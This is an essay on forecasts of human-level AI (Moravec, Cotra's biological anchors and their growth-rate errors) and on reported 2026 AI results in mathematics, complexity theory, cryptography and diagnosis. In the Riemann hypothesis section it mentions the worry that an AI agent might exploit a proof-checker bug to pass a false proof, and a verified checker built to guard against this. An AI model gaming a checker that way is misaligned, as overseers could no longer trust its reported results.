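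Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the estimate of the brain's computing power rose from 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. The last increase came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. But if computers double in power every year, a hundredfold increase delays the forecast date for human-level machines by only about seven years. The assumed budget affected the forecast more. In 1974 Moravec imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, which could build a big enough computer in ten years for a few billion dollars. Waiting until the same power costs $1,000 takes decades longer.

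The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument in 2005 and expected human-level machines by 2029. Both forecasters knew that hardware alone was not enough, and Kurzweil wrote a chapter on software.

Hardware reached Moravec's figure roughly when he predicted. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reports that by 2020 an Nvidia V100 processor performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku was about 4,000 times as fast. No one built a human-level machine with either, so either Moravec's figure was much too low or hardware was not the main obstacle.

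### How much computing a brain does

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power. Modelling the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do seemed to take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave less weight to scaling up from one part of the brain, as Moravec had done with the retina, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and some recent models of its neurons implied higher numbers.

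The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which could erase roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at Landauer's minimum energy per bit. If each operation in an equivalent computer corresponds to at least one bit erased in the brain, the computer needs at most that many operations per second. Carlsmith found this argument fairly persuasive but not conclusive.

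Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and saw an under 10 percent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Both estimates depend on having "the right software", which might be very hard to create. They are also estimates of how much computing power would be enough, and a machine that worked differently from a brain might need less.

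Modern AI developers create much of their software by training, in which they adjust a neural network using many examples. This takes far more computing than running the finished network. In Carlsmith's example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but its developers used about 10¹⁹ to train it, a billion times more. An estimate of the computing needed for training therefore includes part of the software problem that Moravec's method left out.

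### The Biological Anchors model

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a much higher bar than beating researchers at separate tasks. Cotra expected models with far less training to write routine code and to find and summarise papers.

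The model first estimates how much computing the training would have taken with the methods of 2020. For a large neural network, Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the computation the network does per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much information as a person does in a second. Cotra set *F* at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the central estimate for the brain, assuming that engineers' designs would be less efficient. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network, which Cotra put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. The number of training examples is *K* × *P*^α. With α at about 0.8, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

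*H*, the effective horizon, is how long each example must last before the developer can tell whether a change has improved the network or made it worse. It might be seconds for writing grammatical sentences and months for learning a new profession. Cotra called it the biggest source of uncertainty. Training takes roughly 10³² FLOP with a horizon of 30 seconds and about 3 × 10¹⁴ examples, and about a thousand times as much if the horizon is a thousand times longer.

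Cotra used three ranges of horizon and added three other comparisons, or anchors. The weights below are Cotra's, while the medians come from a summary by Epoch AI:

| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As efficient as a person growing up, to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
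| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computing as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32 years, about a billion seconds, does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra set the lifetime anchor well above that, partly because engineers' products are usually less efficient than nature's. If 10²⁴ FLOP were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have done it already. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that the average creature had the nervous system of a nematode worm.

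The second half of the model estimates when developers could afford these amounts. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the computing needed for a fixed level of performance every two to three years. The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a limit of 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP.

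Together these three trends multiply effective compute, the computing used in training times the gain from algorithmic progress, by about 2.5 a year. A template spreadsheet that Cotra published starts in 2025 with a $1 billion training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor is about 26 doublings away, which would take 20 years at 1.3 doublings a year. But spending would reach its ceiling in the early 2040s, which delays the date to the second half of the 2040s. Cotra's full calculation combined all the anchors and gave a probability of about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

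### The error in the growth rate

By 2026, Cotra's forecast looked too late. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, put most current estimates for human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had already revised the forecast to 2040 in 2022. Alexander drew on John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's later version of the model. The report card used growth rates that Epoch AI had measured since the original forecast.

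Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew about 10.7-fold. Alexander gives the figures for algorithmic progress, and dividing them out leaves the growth in physical computing:

| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing used in the largest training runs | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
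| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

About three-quarters of the error, measured in doublings, came from algorithmic progress. The forecasts for spending and prices were close, but they omitted that companies would run their training for longer. The expected 3.6 is higher than the 2.5 that Cotra's long-run trends imply, probably because Cotra predicted a burst of spending before 2025.

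Cotra had relied mainly on one study of algorithmic progress, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition networks, dating from 2012 to 2019, until each matched the 2012 network AlexNet. The newest needed about 44 times less computing than AlexNet. The computing needed had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers could aim directly at an image test but had no such target for transformative AI. Even without that adjustment, effective compute in the forecast would have grown only about 4.7-fold a year.

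The main problem was the choice of task. Later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and by 2019 matching AlexNet was easy. Cotra had warned readers that this part of the model had received the least research.

More recent evidence supports the higher rate. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. For the best-value models, it fell five- to tenfold a year. To separate better methods from cheaper chips and shrinking profits, they looked at open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because any company can run them. Adjusting for the fall in hardware prices left a gain of about threefold a year.

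Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest scores on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. However, they measured the cost of running models, while Cotra's forecast concerns the cost of training them. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, which makes a given level of performance cheaper to run but not cheaper to reach for the first time.

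The gaps in compute in Cotra's model are so large that a faster growth rate moves the date by years. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Reaching 10³⁵ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude more, takes 12 / log₁₀(*g*) years if effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. That is about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold, so the date moves from 2042 to 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because the model assumed that growth in spending would slow. With the measured rates, Crox's version of Davidson's model gives 2030.

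Alexander notes that 2030 fits current opinion, but this is weak support because current opinion rests partly on the same trends and nobody can check the new date yet. In the original model, dates as early as today's median forecast also had less than a 10 percent chance. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, objected two years after the report that it treated the main growth rates as single fixed numbers. If Cotra had given each rate a range, the model would have shown how heavily the result depended on algorithmic progress.

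### Whether brains are a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 dialogue subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". Its first example is Moravec's 1988 forecast of strong AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computing a brain uses is a poor guide to how much a machine needs, because the two may work in entirely different ways. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late, because he expected researchers to find new methods that would make calculations based on 2020 methods irrelevant.

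Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism addressed assumptions the report did not make. Cotra had said that the model probably understated the chances of transformative AI by later dates, because researchers would by then have found other ways to build it.

Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late. According to Alexander, though, this was because existing methods had improved faster than Cotra expected, and no new method had overturned the calculation by early 2026. Alexander also defended the anchors, arguing that the extreme ones cancel out and that using only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result.

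This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the cancellation comes from Cotra's choice of weights and doesn't show that the anchors are right. Cotra gave 35 percent of the weight to anchors below the medium horizon and 35 percent to possibilities above it, so the median was bound to fall near the middle.

A 2026 reply to Alexander argued that combining rough estimates works only if each one has some connection to the facts. If someone multiplies five estimates that are each typically off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if the computing done by nematodes has no bearing on how to build a machine, averaging it with other figures adds nothing.

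According to the same reply, the method had already changed. GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much computing to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from letting models reason for longer before answering. This is a fair criticism of Cotra's model, which counts only training. But longer reasoning also takes computing, and users have to pay for it with every question, so developers can't keep increasing it by orders of magnitude unless computing gets much cheaper.

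The anchors have barely been tested, because the forecast was wrong about the growth rate. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest training runs now equal about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That exceeds the lifetime anchor, but AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is consistent with the low weight Cotra gave that anchor. At the same pace, developers would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2029 and the medium-horizon anchor in about 2032.

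Fast growth also makes errors in estimating the brain's computation matter less. Carlsmith's range for the brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and effective compute grows by that factor of 10,000 in about seven years at 3.6-fold a year, or about four years at 10.7-fold. But if Yudkowsky is right that the brain gives no information about the compute required, the true requirement could lie far outside that range, and even a precise growth rate would not help predict the date.

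### How much still depends on chips

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's report was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing gets cheaper indefinitely, developers will eventually be able to afford even to rerun evolution. Alexander replied that the assumption hardly mattered, because human-level AI seemed likely to arrive before Moore's law broke down.

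Under Cotra's assumptions, computing would become about a thousand times cheaper between 2025 and 2050. Conventional chips might barely allow that, since Ho and colleagues' figures leave room for a fall of at most about 2,300-fold. The millionfold fall that Cotra allowed in the long run would need some other technology. Nostalgebraist's objection is therefore strongest against the probabilities for later in the century, which depend on developers affording the higher anchors.

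Chips have contributed much less to recent growth than Moravec's argument would suggest. Taking the growth in computing per dollar as 1.33- to 1.49-fold a year, the long-run and recent rates for AI hardware, the 10.7-fold growth in effective compute divides up roughly like this:

| Source | Growth per year | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 3.0 times | 46% |
| Higher spending and longer training runs | 2.4 to 2.7 times | 37–42% |
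| More computing per dollar | 1.33 to 1.49 times | 12–17% |

If chips had stopped getting cheaper in 2020 and nothing else had changed, closing the gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 13 to 14 years instead of 12. Even a complete halt in Moore's law therefore makes little difference to forecasts of human-level machines in the early 2030s. Budgets matter more, and they are growing much faster than Cotra assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, though these totals cover more than training. Cotra's model assumed that growth would slow to about 1.4-fold a year after 2025.

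Spending can't keep growing like that for long, and once it stops, the importance of chips depends on algorithmic progress. Suppose AI still falls five orders of magnitude short when budgets level off, which is about the distance from today's largest training runs to the medium-horizon anchor. The table shows how long closing the gap would then take:

| Algorithmic progress | Computing per dollar grows 1.33-fold a year | Computing per dollar stops growing |
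|---|---|---|
| 3.0-fold a year, as measured | 8 years | 10 years |
| 1.3-fold a year, as Cotra expected | 21 years | 44 years |

The end of Moore's law would delay human-level machines by about two years if algorithmic progress is fast, and by more than two decades if it is slow. These figures may somewhat understate the dependence on chips, because researchers test new methods by training models, and algorithmic progress might slow if they could no longer afford larger experiments.

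## The case that machines are overtaking human researchers

People who think machines are overtaking researchers can now point to finished work instead of arguing from trends in computing power. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* traces the results back to May 2026, when an OpenAI model became the first language model to settle a somewhat famous mathematical problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI released 706 more results at once in October. By early December, AI systems, some working closely with mathematicians, had also proved the Riemann hypothesis, solved the Navier–Stokes problem and overturned several standard assumptions of theoretical computer science.

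### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a number *s* greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and it has a standard extension to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that all the other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers spread out. Because the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below 10⁴⁰, about 10³⁸, is off by less than 4 × 10²⁰, so roughly its first 17 digits are reliable.

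On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which do for the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … what the zeta function does for all primes.

The proof derives from an argument Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a simpler problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Suppose a polynomial of degree 1,000 is zero at every solution. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so there are at most 1,000 solutions. If the polynomial is zero ten times at each solution, as (*x* − 2)¹⁰ is at 2, there are at most 100. Mathematicians confirm a repeated zero by differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to differentiation.

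According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found a substitute in a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The links are theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. In an account partly reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and directed Claude to the matching situation in the full problem. Claude then proposed a chain of √*X* links for a sum over the primes and their powers up to *X*, or 1,000 links when *X* is a million.

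Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted to not being an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The work took about six weeks. Alpöge's timeline runs from October to 16 November, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

Nobody could read the proof in the form Alpöge released. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel can check every step of an argument. A machine-written prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. James Maynard of Oxford warned in a New York Times report, reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, that a Lean file can prove something other than what its author intended. That did not happen here. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes two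 safeguards: experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The two communities certified the proof a day after its release.

Programs that check proofs can have bugs too. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). According to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has seen no agent try this unasked, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean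 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in the proof in just over three minutes.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Both versions passed the checks that Rubinstein describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein is also drafting a guide for human readers with help from three companies' AI systems. The draft is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

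Google DeepMind added another result in number theory on 2 December, according to Radar Digital. A team of AI agents running an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of a conjecture that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in the 1980s. A computer checked the main theorems. The conjecture concerns number systems in which a number can be factored in more than one way. If √−5 counts as a whole number, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and the conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group should occur.

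### Fluids that blow up

Fluids such as water obey the Navier–Stokes equations, which amount to Newton's law of motion for each small parcel of fluid:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∇²*u* + *f*

The left side is the parcel's acceleration, where *u* is velocity. The right side adds the push of the pressure *p*, the friction due to the viscosity ν, and any outside force *f*. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly in three dimensions could "blow up", reaching infinite speed after a finite time. The fluid's own motion can squeeze a vortex, making it spin faster and faster, while viscosity smooths out differences in speed.

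Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to any of four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. Two of them allow an outside force, which must be smooth so that the blowup can't simply come from the force. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof of blowup for these two versions, along with a translation into Lean, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

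OpenAI's staff began with easier problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on Euler's equations, which leave out viscosity. These agents were copies of an internal model that worked on their own and exchanged messages. The company then put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes and had a proof after about 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

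On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved the stronger result that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao outlines their method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blow-up without a force for Euler's equations. They used AI heavily in both proofs and produced Lean versions of them.

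### The dispute over credit

Alpöge and Buckmaster had been working on blowup for about a year when OpenAI announced its result in September. Their collaboration was private, though Alpöge worked for Anthropic. They used both Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. On 15 August they obtained blowup with a smooth force for Euler's equations, according to *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

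They built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Tao (2026) explains, the method repeatedly adds small, fine ripples to a flow. The larger motion amplifies each set of ripples exponentially, so that it dominates the flow by the time the next, finer set is added. When Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa applied the approach to similar equations, they needed a force that was not fully smooth.

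Buckmaster objects that OpenAI started only after hearing about this work and then took the same unusual route, blowup with a smooth force. He had put all the drafts into OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI told him that its model did not look up user data, but he says it did not answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on his sessions. He also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor, and asked Buckmaster why he would want to ruin his own career. Buckmaster does not accuse OpenAI of stealing his work and says he doesn't know whether it used his data, according to The Insider's *Зачем вам разрушать карьеру?*.

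OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort on 1 September. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, by the programmer Willison (2026), quotes the company's statement that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. OpenAI thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Live Science reports OpenAI's statement that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months, which include the August breakthrough, could not have influenced the model. Bubeck called the allegations false and inflammatory, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on Euler's equations with a smooth force.

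### Assumptions about hard problems

Computer scientists can rarely prove that a problem is hard, so they assume that a few well-studied problems are hard and show that others are at least as hard. In October 2026, AI systems proved several of these assumptions false.

The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to make each of *n* variables true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying all the combinations takes 2ⁿ attempts, about a million for 20 variables and a billion for 30. Better algorithms had lowered the base from 2 to about 1.3. According to the hypothesis, the base could never fall below some constant *c* greater than 1, so the hardest puzzles would always need at least *c*ⁿ steps.

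On 16 October, an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that beats this limit, with no human input, as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The exponent *o*(*n*) grows more slowly than *n*, so for large enough *n* the algorithm needs fewer steps than *c*^*n* for any fixed *c* above 1, even 1.0001. OpenAI released its own AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October, with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Many results about the hardness of other problems had assumed the hypothesis and lost that support.

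The refutation doesn't settle whether P equals NP, which is the question of whether an algorithm can solve 3-SAT in time at most a fixed power of *n*. An algorithm can be faster than every exponential and still slower than any fixed power of *n*. Such an algorithm may also be faster than existing 3-SAT programs only on puzzles far larger than anyone needs to solve.

Four other results from October and November concern equally basic problems:

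| Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM: do any three of *n* numbers add up to zero? | Researchers assumed about *n*² steps were necessary | *n*^1.9992 steps are enough |
| Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places | Researchers assumed about *n*³ steps were necessary | *n*^2.9995 steps are enough |
| Linear programming | No efficient algorithm whose count of arithmetic steps ignored the length of the numbers | Such an algorithm exists |
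| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture: a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron | Open | False |

The improvements to 3SUM and shortest routes are tiny. For a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is less than 2 percent smaller than *n*². The improvements matter because researchers had built other hardness results on the assumption that no such saving was possible. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*.

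On 24 November, OpenAI released the results on linear programming and the Hirsch conjecture, which the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization. Linear programming finds the best plan under simple proportional constraints, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. The possible plans form a polyhedron, and the best one lies at a corner. The simplex method, the classic way to find it, moves from corner to corner along the edges. Since the Hirsch conjecture is false, some of these paths have to be very long whichever edges the method follows. The disproof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs.

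### Encryption and diagnosis

According to The Record, on 30 November Anthropic published four papers of results on lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Some new encryption systems rely on the difficulty of finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which cryptographers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new attack. The main result is a quantum algorithm whose running time, for certain lattices with extra structure, grows much more slowly than an exponential.

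Lean confirmed the proofs, but it can't show how much an attack threatens encryption in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, judged that threat in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. The panel found that the attack does not break the US standards, but it expects the attack to improve.

Microsoft has studied an ability that proofs don't test, which is deciding what evidence to gather. In a paper published in Science in October 2026, its researchers gave simulated medical cases to an AI system called MAI-DxO and to generalist physicians, who had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* gives the share of correct diagnoses:

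| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The first row probably overstates the machine's advantage, because a generalist would normally send such a patient to a specialist. The emergency cases are a fairer test, and physicians were still wrong more than two and a half times as often as the machine on those. Simulated cases leave out the physical examination, and each has a known answer. The study is therefore good evidence about one research task, choosing the next test based on the last result, but weaker evidence about discovering a disease that nobody has described.

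### Why the results may generalise

Machines have passed the single-result threshold in several fields by producing findings that people had sought for decades. Sceptics can't say that an AI company picked the Riemann hypothesis because it happened to suit the company's models, as they could about the famous problems solved before November. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that has a definite test. Understanding AI considers it equally possible that the ability extends little beyond mathematics and coding.

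The cost of such work is already modest for a problem of this importance and is likely to fall. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. At the public GPT-6 Astra price that Willison uses, those tokens would cost about $6.5 million, though the internal model may cost more to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Two more years at that pace would reduce the cost to between $65,000 and $260,000, roughly what it costs to employ one or two researchers for a year.

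A company can also run many copies at once. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, as many as one person works in 440 years. The agents may have repeated one another's attempts, so this is not the same as 440 years of a mathematician's time. But a company with enough chips can copy a trained model immediately, whereas training another mathematician takes decades.

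Copies are especially useful when a program can check their work. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* explains that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments, but only arguments that pass Lean's checks count. In a subject without such a program, somebody would have to read them all.

### How much the machines needed people

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", according to Off the Kuff. If Alpöge's skill mattered as much as Claude's, these results are weaker evidence of what machines can do alone.

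The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the clearest evidence that a machine can sometimes do research without human guidance. Claude found the central algorithm with no human input, and another company's AI also refuted the hypothesis that month. It seems unlikely that both systems depended on hints from an unusually gifted mathematician.

People played a larger part in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster says the company first told him that its staff had done little beyond giving the model the problem, according to The Insider. He then learned that a whole team had worked on it and had set easier problems first. The rumour may have helped too, because a company will spend far more on a problem if it believes someone has just solved it. If OpenAI's account is right, the agents still found the mathematics themselves, but if the model had learned from Buckmaster's drafts,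 some of the strategy came from him and Alpöge. Either way, machines did much of the work on both sides. Buckmaster and Alpöge's own work owed a lot to AI, and Buckmaster called the machine-written proof "the most horrendous" he had seen.

Guidance probably mattered most for the Riemann hypothesis. In August Anthropic reported that its staff had asked Claude to attempt the problem. Claude did not solve it, but found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Three months later, with Alpöge choosing the route, Claude reached a proof. Anthropic's models may have improved in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of his guidance. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a number theorist's blog post, credits Alpöge with perhaps more success than anyone else in using AI to prove theorems. The writer suspects that both skill and access to better models and more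 computing contributed, but can't tell how much each did.

A person working without AI may also have been close to a proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete draft of about 900 pages after almost 12 years of work on the hypothesis. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers the draft credible and without major gaps, while Persiflage is much more doubtful. If the draft is correct, people could have proved the hypothesis without AI, though Claude and Alpöge needed far less time.

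Alpöge's guidance only slightly weakens the claim that machines have passed the single-result threshold. Many expert number theorists had worked on the hypothesis since 1859 without proving it, and Claude supplied steps that Alpöge did not fully understand. His guidance weakens the argument about copies more. Anthropic can run thousands of copies of Claude, but if each major proof needs someone like Alpöge to pick the approach, the number of such people limits how many proofs it can attempt. There may be more such people than it seems, since Alpöge was able to guide the work without mastering all the mathematics in it.

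People also chose the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes as targets. Claude's August result is a partial exception, because nobody had asked for it. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

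## The case that people will stay ahead in much of research

People who expect machines to overtake researchers slowly, or only in part, can accept every proof of 2026, because a program could check those proofs and most of science has no such program. The best-known defenders of this view are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, who call AI a "normal technology". Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, explains that they consider AI important and class it with electricity, the car and the internet. They gave their current position in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology in the summer of 2026. They expect agents to keep making AI systems faster and more efficient, because anyone can measure speed and efficiency, but they don't expect such work alone to produce explosive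 progress.

The researcher Ege Erdil gave a different argument for slow progress in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Solving hard reasoning problems is only part of most jobs, and Erdil expected the other abilities, such as carrying out a long plan, to require far more computing power. If that estimate is right, limits on money and electricity are a serious obstacle.

### Research without a quick test

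A mechanical test lets a machine discard bad attempts without a person reading them. It also makes training cheaper, because developers can reward every correct answer automatically. Research that lacks such a test offers neither advantage.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent months adjusting the training of a small language model by hand, then let an AI agent continue overnight. The agent found improvements he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. He concluded that researchers should get out of the way wherever an objective measure exists, but doubted that the gains would extend to work that is harder to measure: "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

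A system called ASI-Arch shows how much a machine can achieve when it has a score to improve. It looked for better designs for linear attention, a way for a language model to relate different parts of a text that takes little computation. *ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей* (2026) describes how it proposed changes, wrote the code, trained the models and used the results in its next attempt. Of 1,773 designs, 1,350 passed a first screening and about 150 went on to larger trials, where 105 gave better results. The best raised the starting design's average test score by 0.97 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a strong human design. The five most promising designs kept their advantage on six sets of tests not used in the earlier stages, so their gains were not limited to tests the system had already seen.

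Agents can do more than adjust settings, as ASI-Arch showed by proposing new designs, but other agents have done worse at finding ideas. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set agents to work on a public contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Over about 10,000 runs, the agents searched through settings and combined known methods very well, but they struggled to find new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* contrasts deep and shallow contributions to such work. Muon, a training method that people developed for the same contest in 2024, cut training time by 21 percent. An AI system made one routine for graphics processors more than 15 percent faster than the best human version, and the experts who had set the task judged its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

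### Agents on two unpublished questions

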